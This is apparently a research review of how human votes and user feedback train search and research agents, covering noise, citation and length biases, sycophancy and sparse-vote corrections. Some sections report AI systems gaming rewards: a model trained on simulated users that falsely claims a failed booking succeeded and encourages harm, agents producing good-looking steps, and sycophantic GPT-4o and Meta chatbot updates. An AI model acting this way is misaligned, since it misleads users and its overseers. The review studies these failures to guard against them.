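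Two reinforcement learning studies seem to disagree about how much noise harms training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and randomly inverted the test results used as rewards. Performance stayed within one point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong reference answers in mathematics lowered accuracy by 1.5% when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8% when they made up all of it. In a database task, people had written the wrong answer to 62% of the questions, and training on the uncorrected data gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected data.

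The main difference between the two studies is probably whether errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and in their main test they inverted the results of all attempts at a problem together. With a noise rate p, this multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 2p, so 20% noise reduces it to 60% of its true value without changing its sign. When they inverted attempts separately, 10% noise lowered the same model's score by about two points. Zhu and Kang's errors were fixed and depended on the question, and correction methods designed for random errors did not help.

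Errors in votes can be random or systematic. When many readers vote on similar steps, their slips tend to cancel out, but if most readers trust a well-written press release, the same error recurs in every trajectory that contains one. None of these experiments used votes on a search agent's steps, so their thresholds are only a rough guide for such votes.

### When disagreement is information

Two annotators can mark different passages without disagreeing. If one downvotes passage 3 of the drug report for repeating the press release and another upvotes passage 2 for describing the trial, a developer can use both votes. Highlights rarely overlap in CH-Wang and colleagues' data, but this is therefore weak evidence of conflict. Annotators contradict each other only when they vote in opposite directions on the same text, and even then they may be judging different qualities.

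When people differ in taste, averaging their votes can erase the minority's preference. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short report and 40% prefer a detailed one. A majority vote labels the short report as better every time. Soft labels and the Bradley-Terry formula preserve the 60–40 split as a small difference in scores, but an agent trained to maximize its score will still write the short report for everyone.

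Some remedies for noise can erase real disagreement because they treat it as error. Dawid and Skene's method assumes one correct label per item, so it rates a person who consistently prefers detailed reports as unreliable when most others prefer short ones. If that person nearly always votes against the majority, the method counts their vote for the detailed report as evidence for the short one. The robust loss by Wang and colleagues has a similar flaw, because their proof assumes that everyone would choose the same answer if there were no noise. If 30% of readers truly prefer report B and the developer allows for 40% error, the reward model moves toward predicting that everyone prefers A.

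*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that it would be fairer to weight annotators by how consistent each one's votes are, for example over time or across different wordings of a question. A consistent minority would keep its full weight. A developer could then train separate reward models for different groups, or have the agent ask readers how much detail they want.

None of this applies to factual questions. The reduction in hospital stays was 0.4 days, no matter how many readers accepted 2.1. Developers should therefore combine readers' votes only when the question is about accuracy.

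### Whether user feedback teaches anything

A study by Liu and colleagues of chat conversations raises the strongest doubts about learning from users. They used a language model to find messages in which users complained about an answer, then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from scratch or using the complaint. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers at a time. The table shows the results for the WildChat dataset. MTBench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones.

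| Answers used for training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Questions that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same questions, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MTBench and the worst on WildBench. The researchers suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts its performance when the instructions are already clear. KTO training only on whether users had approved or complained also gave mixed results. It raised Mistral's score in all four tests, one of them negligibly, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both sources of conversations.

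The feedback in this test was very noisy. On full conversations, the model used to detect feedback correctly classified only 55% of messages as positive, negative or neither. Only about 30% of the messages it labeled negative were negative. Praise was also a poor guide to quality, since some users praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. An explicit downvote removes the need to detect feedback, but it can still be a poor guide to quality.

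#### The reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback improves revised answers and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise answers with and without the user's feedback. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

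But when another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions without feedback changed the style more often, and Gemini seems to have favored that.

One important weakness of the reply is that its evidence comes from revising answers, not from training. A model told "you mixed up the dates" can fix the dates in that answer, but this doesn't show that training on such messages would prevent the mistake in answers to new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training but did not test this.

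The second weakness is the check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. A model did this too, by comparing each revision with the user's feedback, even though only one of the two revisions was based on that feedback. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples). The same decisions determined which cases counted as the most telling, so the 34% and 54% are also uncertain.

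Their evidence from artificial errors is stronger. They took a capable model's answers to difficult questions, inserted one error into each, and wrote feedback about it. Kappa was 0.81 in this test. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. When only the revision with feedback was right, the judge chose it 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Automatic judges therefore miss real corrections, especially of errors that a strong model can't find on its own.

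This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, because GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks. A judge with a general bias against feedback should have lowered the MTBench scores too, but those mostly rose. A judge that fails mainly on hard questions would fit both results. Settling this would require training two copies of a model, one with the feedback and one without, and testing them on new questions with known answers.

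The results most relevant to votes may be those comparing different amounts of feedback. With the artificial errors, telling the model how to fix the problem raised the share of fixes by 9 to 32 points, pointing out the problem without the solution raised it by 6 to 17, and stating only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10. A downvote on a whole report is like that last kind of feedback. A downvote on passage 3 also shows where the problem is, and a short comment such as "this is from the manufacturer" would show what it is.

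Comments can also help to separate errors from tastes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. The feedback that did not apply to everyone was like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. Training on such a request as if it were a correction would make the recipe worse for most other people.

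## When votes reward appearance instead of accuracy

Unlike random errors, a bias that most readers share does not shrink as votes accumulate. Suppose two passages are equally accurate, and readers choose the one with more links 55% of the time. With 100 votes, the measured share could easily fall between 45% and 65%, so the preference might go unnoticed. With 10,000 votes, it would fall between 54% and 56%, which makes the bias easier for a reward model to learn.

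### How training amplifies a small bias

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference gives the passage with more links a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so a smaller β lets it drift further from the reference model. If half of the agent's passages had many links before training, the share afterwards would be:

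| β | Passages with many links |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

A slight preference among readers can therefore become a near-constant habit of the agent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the original policy's outputs. The behaviour's frequency changes little if the original policy almost never or almost always behaves that way. Their analysis of reward models assumes unlimited votes, so collecting more would not help.

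They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger pool increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, where corrections scored higher.

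### What sways readers in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on search-based answers. On a public website, users asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for one. In seven weeks, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 explicit votes on 13 models. Users voted on whole answers, typically a few hundred words long, rather than on research steps or long reports.

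Three experts judged 100 of the examples to check that users were not voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to nearly 80%. Some disagreement is also legitimate, since only the user knows what they wanted to find out.

The team then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

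P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B) + γd]))

Here s is a model's general strength, d is the normalized difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and γ is the coefficient to estimate. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer leading by one unit of d wins when the two models are equally strong.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
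|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Length, on simple factual questions | 0.156 | 53.9% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Cites technology sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Cites community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
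| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | |

The most worrying result is that irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones. These estimates come from about 800 conversations. A language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited, and experts checked a subset of the model's decisions.

#### What the correlations can show

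Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Models that search more widely may write better answers that also have more citations, so users could have good reasons to prefer them. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, so the number of irrelevant citations may partly reflect the answer's length or coverage. The preference against Wikipedia may also be sound, because its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about the news.

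The effect of citations also varied with the type of question. It was largest for questions that asked for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as debugging. This may be because users can try out a suggested fix but have no quick way to test an analysis.

### Experiments with false citations

In a randomized experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links significantly increased trust, and broken or made-up links increased it as much as valid ones.

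Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in short chatbot answers. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers less when the citations were taken at random from other people's questions than when the citations were relevant. That differs from Li and Aral's result, perhaps because a link about an unrelated topic is easier to spot than a plausible false one.

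Participants could display a citation's address by moving the mouse over it. They did so in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. When they checked random citations this way, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. But participants chose when to check, and they were probably more likely to check answers they already doubted. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust.

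Both experiments measured stated trust instead of votes. But together with the Search Arena results, they make it likely that people approve of an answer partly just because it contains links.

### From whole answers to steps and passages

People voting on passages may upvote a confident sentence without opening its source. Passage 1 of the drug report claims that hospital stays fell by 2.1 days. If it linked to the trial, the link would be genuine and relevant, but readers would see that the figure should be 0.4 only if they found the right row of the results table. The evidence that readers would upvote such a passage is indirect, because it comes from studies of whole answers. Highlighting a single sentence might make people more careful, or it might make a confident sentence more persuasive by removing the context.

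When readers vote on steps, they may reward a fluent description of a poor search. At step 3, the agent could write that it was "consulting the manufacturer's official summary to establish the key findings", which sounds more diligent than "opening result 2" at step 4. Because the agent writes these descriptions itself, training can improve them without improving the search. The evidence is weaker here. GPT Researcher's steps had a low upvote rate even though its reports were popular, which is consistent with readers judging the description but does not prove it. The agents that learned to produce good-looking steps through reward hacking were exploiting learned scores, not direct votes from readers.

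### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model with repeated rounds of KTO on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded this. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often real votes would produce it.

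#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

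OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company published no experiment isolating the effect of the votes, so how much they contributed is unknown.

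OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among their measures. A trial that relies on the same kind of approval as the training reward is poorly suited to revealing a bias they share.

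#### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment with users of Meta's chatbot, who could give a response a heart and did so for about one message in 1,000. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting every response without one as a negative example. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight this reward received.

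| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Its tone also became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The length of its answers hardly changed, so a check for longer answers would have missed these changes.

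The reward model predicted votes well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Yet the team found it poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. A reward model that predicts votes accurately may therefore not give accurate answers higher scores.

### How much of the blame belongs to votes

Human preferences do not always favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. It took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

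| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference was appropriate because the user was right. When the user was wrong, the result depended on the dataset. Users on the public website that also hosts Search Arena strongly preferred answers that endorsed false moral or interpersonal claims, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that did not. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the instructions and choice of annotators may explain only part of the difference.

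*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. On average, the models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which training can increase or decrease sycophancy. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with published recipes, so they are weak evidence about a product that trains on its own users' votes. Still, an agent may have learned to add links to its reports for appearance long before anyone votes on them, and training on unbiased votes would then have to undo the habit.

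### Controlling for length and citations

Miroyan and colleagues recalculated their models' scores after controlling for length, number of citations and types of source. The scores moved closer together, especially among models from the same company, which suggests that these features account for much of the original differences in score. A developer could similarly fit separate terms for length and links while training a reward model, then leave those terms out when scoring new reports.

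This also removes deserved credit. If careful research leads to both more citations and better answers, the citation term absorbs some of the credit for the better answers. The method also works only for features that the developer thought to measure, and a confident tone or an impressive account of a search is harder to quantify than the number of links.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the example with links, the equivalent penalty would be 0.20 for passages with many links, which would keep their share at 50% for any β. However, the fault is hard to detect during training. For unsupported citations, the detector would have to read the cited pages, and the policy could learn to exploit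 the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training.

Removing a bias from inside a reward model also gives mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to cancel the internal signal for agreeing with the user's suggested answer. On one set of questions, all five reward models became less likely to abandon a correct judgement for the user's wrong one, and the best result was a drop from 54.5% to 30.2%. But on a set of mathematics questions, one model's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

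### What experts add

Experts are more likely to notice a wrong claim, but asking them only for an overall preference leaves much of their knowledge unused. Hwang, Naik and colleagues studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model grades research reports on computer science. Five paid experts ranked sets of three reports by overall quality, which produced 600 pairs with two judgements each.

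These rankings were moderately useful for comparing whole systems. The correlation between the experts' ranking of the six systems and the model's was 0.40, or 0.60 on pairs where the experts agreed with each other (measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones). For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25.

The experts also judged specific qualities. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from four experts who chose questions near their own field, and the second comes from five who wrote questions on topics they knew very well.

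| Quality graded by the model | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' judgement of that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the necessary points | 25.0% / 25.3% | 58.3% / 60.0% |
| Stays relevant | 31.7% / 22.7% | 43.3% / 54.7% |
| Citations support their claims | 53.3% / 49.3% | 50.0% / 50.7% |
| Claims have full support | 43.3% / 49.3% | 63.3% / 53.3% |

A preference for one report is therefore weak evidence of whether it covers the necessary points. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences to rank systems and separate labels, matched to the grader's instructions, to judge single qualities. Asking separately about citations helped less, partly because the experts and the model had picked different claims to check. When both judged the same claims, agreement rose to 75% on whether citations supported their claims and 69% on whether claims were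 fully supported.

These comparisons use a model's grade as the standard, and that grade may be wrong. On overall quality, the model agreed with the experts who knew the topic best on 57.3% of 75 pairs, compared with 65.0% of 60 pairs for experts who knew it less well. Hwang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model can imitate a general researcher but not a specialist, though with so few pairs it could be chance.

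Experts' tastes differ too. Two experts ranking the same pair agreed only 55% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. One expert mostly preferred relevance and coverage, while another cared more about support for claims. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 if the expert also judged the separate qualities. At the average wage of $31 an hour, each set cost about $25 to rank, or $47 with the additional judgments.

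#### Who asks the question

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the question. In *Search Arena* and *Deep Research Comparator*, people voted on answers to their own questions. Independent annotators might show less of this bias, but they would know less about what the asker wanted. A developer could have the asker judge usefulness and someone else judge accuracy.

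### Separate questions and checked sources

With a single upvote button, a reader cannot approve of the style without also seeming to approve of the facts. Separate buttons for "well written" and "accurate" would let readers vote on each, but a reader who has not opened the source can judge accuracy only from an impression, which the writing may have shaped.

A stricter rule is to count a vote on accuracy only if the reader opened the cited page first. Hwang and colleagues had their experts do something similar by choosing five to eight central claims in each report and comparing them with the evidence provided. But a reader can open a page without reading it carefully, and the extra work means fewer votes for the same money.

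Checking a citation also does not show whether the source is reliable. Passage 3 of the drug report would pass the check because the press release does say that patients "recover faster", but the press release is a poor source. Annotators would need a separate question about source quality, and for a medical trial, many of them would need expertise to answer it.

### When the annotator cannot check the step

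A vote is useful only if readers vote differently on good and bad work. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of the figures it reports, and readers who see only the agent's text downvote 5% of all figures, right or wrong. The chance that a downvoted figure is wrong is still 10%, so the vote is no evidence of accuracy, however many readers agree. If the platform showed the relevant line of the source, readers might downvote 80% of the misread figures and still 5% of the correct ones. A downvote would then raise the chance of an error to 64%, and an upvote would lower it to about 2%.

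Votes can also do harm. Readers may prefer a misread figure if it sounds more impressive than the correct one, as 2.1 days does compared with 0.4, and training will then favour the mistake. Even with unbiased readers, training discourages only the errors they notice, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones they can't see. The booking agent of Williams and colleagues is an extreme case, because its users could not see the failed tool call. Displaying every step reveals such failures, but only to readers who look at the step and understand it.

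The platform could help annotators by showing the evidence next to the claim. Research systems tested on ScholarQA-CS2 are already asked for excerpts from the sources they cite. For step 5 of the drug trajectory, the platform could show the results table, including the row for all patients, beside the agent's reading of it. But if the agent chooses the excerpt, it could pick the row for the subgroup and make its mistake look well supported, so the excerpt should include the surrounding text.

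Another way is to have a language model compare claims with sources and point out possible errors. Miroyan and colleagues' method for classifying citations could serve this purpose. But annotators may simply accept the model's opinion. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts that a model disagreed with them about a passage's relevance, those judging a topic near their field switched to the model's answer more often than those who knew the topic deeply. An assistant that shows the relevant line without giving a verdict would leave more of the judgement to the annotator.

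General warnings might make annotators more suspicious of everything without making them better at finding errors. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlighting of the AI's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. Showing annotators other people's votes is also risky, because positive ratings from other users raised trust in the same experiment and negative ones lowered it.

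Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by written rules or by other models. One such proposal is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides. In the drug example, one model would defend the 2.1-day figure and the other would point to the row that gives 0.4. A human judge would then need to check only that row, not the whole trial report. Debate works only if the opposing model finds the error and the judge can recognize the decisive evidence. It is an open question whether it would improve votes on the steps of a long search.

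## Too few votes for long trajectories

A model learns little from even accurate votes when there are too few of them. *Deep Research Comparator* collected 216 downvotes on steps, while PRM800K, the mathematics dataset, has about 800,000 step labels. Lightman and colleagues had collected 1,085,590 labels for PRM800K but discarded about a quarter, including those used for quality control.

Public products have many more users, but few of them vote. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If readers voted on 0.6% of a search agent's steps, forty-step runs would yield about one vote for every four runs, and collecting as many votes as PRM800K has labels would take over three million runs.

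The same researchers also inferred feedback from users' next messages, which let them assess about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for the buttons. But only about 0.2% of turns showed an extremely negative reaction, and 0.03% an extremely positive one.

### Which steps go without votes

People vote on what strikes them, so the steps without votes are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about three quarters of which were positive in late 2024. It warns that raters are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may not be typical.

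In an invented example, readers see 1,000 steps and every vote they cast is correct, but they vote on the agent's choices of source ten times as often as on its reading of a source.

| Kind of step | Steps | Bad steps | Chance of a vote | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Reading a source | 800 | 80 | 5% | 36 | 4 |

Of all the steps, 18% are actually bad, but 39% of the votes are downvotes. If the developer treats every blank as good, only 5% of steps look bad. Among reading steps, only 0.5% look bad, although 10% are. A reward model trained on those labels would learn that agents almost never misread a source. Labelling blanks as neutral has a similar effect, because the model learns to call nearly every reading step neutral.

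Leaving blanks out of the loss avoids these false labels and gives the right share of bad steps within each kind of step. But a fifth of the steps still get 100 of the 140 votes, so the model learns mainly to judge choices of source. If it can't distinguish the two kinds, it will also overestimate how often a reading step is bad.

### Weighting votes by their chance of being cast

A developer can correct the imbalance by dividing each vote's loss by p, the chance that its step would get a vote:

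loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(vote)/p

The sum covers only the steps with votes, while N is the number of steps displayed. In the example, each vote on a choice of source counts twice and each vote on a reading step counts 20 times. The weighted votes then stand for 820 good steps and 180 bad ones, which match the true counts. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) uses this division for ratings in recommender systems and proves that the resulting average is correct under its assumptions. *CausalRM* applies such weights to reward models and combines them with a correction for mistaken feedback.

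However, a few votes can dominate the estimate. If chance produced seven downvotes on reading steps instead of four, the estimated share of bad steps would rise from 18% to 24%. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the original votes would give an estimate of 23%. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes this instability and the difficulty of estimating p as known weaknesses of the approach.

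#### What the platform must log

A reader has to see a step before voting on it, so p is the chance of seeing the step multiplied by the chance of voting on it once seen. To estimate p, the platform should log which steps each reader scrolled to or opened, where each step appeared, how long its text was, and whether the reader voted before or after reading the report, as well as the votes themselves. The developer can then train a small model to predict from these records whether a step gets a vote.

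Even a perfect log can't show whether readers vote more often on bad steps than on good ones, because nobody knows the quality of the steps without votes. Suppose 10% of reading steps are bad, and readers vote on 20% of the bad ones but only 4% of the good ones. They would then cast about 16 downvotes and 29 upvotes, and 36% of reading steps would appear to be bad.

The safest solution is to ask each reader about two steps that the platform picks at random. In a run of forty steps, each step then has a 5% chance of being picked. As long as readers answer, p is known, but the bias returns if many of them skip the question.

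Weighting also cannot help when p is zero, because if no reader notices a misread figure, there is no downvote to weight. If readers upvote the step because the figure sounds plausible, weighting makes those mistaken upvotes count more.

#### When users can only approve

Some products record only approval, such as copying an answer or clicking a heart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model such a signal as depending on two hidden facts: whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to react at all. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains a separate small network to estimate each.

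Suppose the networks estimate an 80% chance that a user likes a response and a 30% chance that a user who likes it will copy it. The user doesn't copy it. The chance that the user liked it but didn't copy it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the total chance of no copy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. The training therefore treats the response as 74% liked (0.56/0.76) instead of disliked.

The team simulated this kind of feedback from three public datasets of ratings and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

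| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every blank as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Also weight by the chance of a reaction | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Weighting alone hardly helped because it still counted missing reactions as dislikes. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when users rarely reacted. On UltraFeedback, it led the first method by about 65 points when users reacted to 10% of the responses they liked and by about 10 points when they reacted to 90%.

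These gains may be smaller with real users. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes its estimates of the hidden facts are correct. But a record of copying determines only the product of the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. A response that everyone likes and few people copy therefore looks the same as one that few people like and all of them copy. A small sample of explicit votes, including downvotes, would help tell these cases apart.

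### The OpenHands critic

Another way to cope with missing votes is to give the model something else to learn from every part of a trajectory. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Its critic is a reward model that reads a record of the agent's work and predicts whether the agent succeeded.

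#### Sparse outcomes and plentiful behaviours

The data came from 38,241 real conversations, which the team split into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that the work is finished. Even after this split, segments average 38,000 tokens.

The team inferred success from what happened to the code instead of using human votes, because it considered users' ratings too subjective and noisy. It used two signs of success. The first is whether the project accepted, or merged, the proposed change that contained the work. Every segment that contributed to the change gets the same label. The second is code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged version. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

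To use the other segments, the team had OpenAI's o3 model label every segment for 24 behaviours. Thirteen concern the agent's faults, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Most of the others concern the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. o3's input did not include whether the code survived. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the behaviours on every segment and the outcome wherever one was available.

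On benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 points lower when there were faults such as incomplete work or insufficient testing. The links were weaker in real use, where the success rate was 13 points lower when the user asked to undo the work.

#### What the behaviours added

The first two columns below show AUC on real conversations, the chance that the critic scores a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.50. The last two columns show how often the critic picked a correct solution from eight attempts at a bug in SWE-bench Verified.

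| Training data | AUC, merge | AUC, survival | Best of 8, merge critic | Best of 8, survival critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Adding real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Adding real outcomes and behaviours | 0.58 | 0.69 | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark runs were no better than guessing in real use. Learning the behaviours improved predictions of code survival but worsened predictions of merging. The improvement, to an AUC of 0.69, depended on counting a segment as successful only if all its code survived. AUC was 0.54 when half was enough and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact share. Behaviours improved the prediction of real outcomes in only one of these four versions.

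The much larger gain from choosing among attempts, 15.9 points, was measured only on the 148 of 500 bugs with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. On the full set, it is about 4.7 points. The eight attempts also came from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. It gained 14.8 points when choosing among four attempts from both models, so the smaller number of attempts does not explain the difference. Much of the 15.9-point gain may come from the critic recognizing which model's work is usually better.

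The team also tested stopping at the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This gained 17.7 points and needed only 1.35 attempts on average. But the benchmark-only critic, which was worse than random at choosing among eight attempts, gained 12.9 points with the same rule, so this comparison seems to make every critic look better than it is.

#### Using the critic to choose training data

The team fine-tuned a coding model with 30 billion parameters on 3,673 segments, chosen in three different ways.

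| Training segments | Bugs fixed, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

A model trained on segments the critic chose fixed six more bugs than the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. A model trained on segments with a known good outcome fixed 19 more than the original. Real outcomes for a few segments were more useful here than the critic's predictions for all of them.

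A developer of research agents could copy the design by having a model label every step for behaviours such as repeating a search or citing a page the agent never opened, then training one reward model on those labels and the votes. The selection bias would remain, because the reward model would learn what readers approve of only from the steps they chose to judge, just as the outcome part of the OpenHands critic learned only from segments whose code the team could trace to a proposed change.

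### Turning report votes into criteria

Votes on whole reports are easier to collect than votes on every step, and a model can learn from them which criteria to apply. The alternative is to pay experts to write the criteria. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for deep research agents, took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce about 2,500 criteria.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* instead started from 5,651 pairs of reports. Each pair was judged by three of sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree. The team had first removed clearly poor reports, so the experts compared two good ones. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on arts and daily life.

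#### Training the criteria writer

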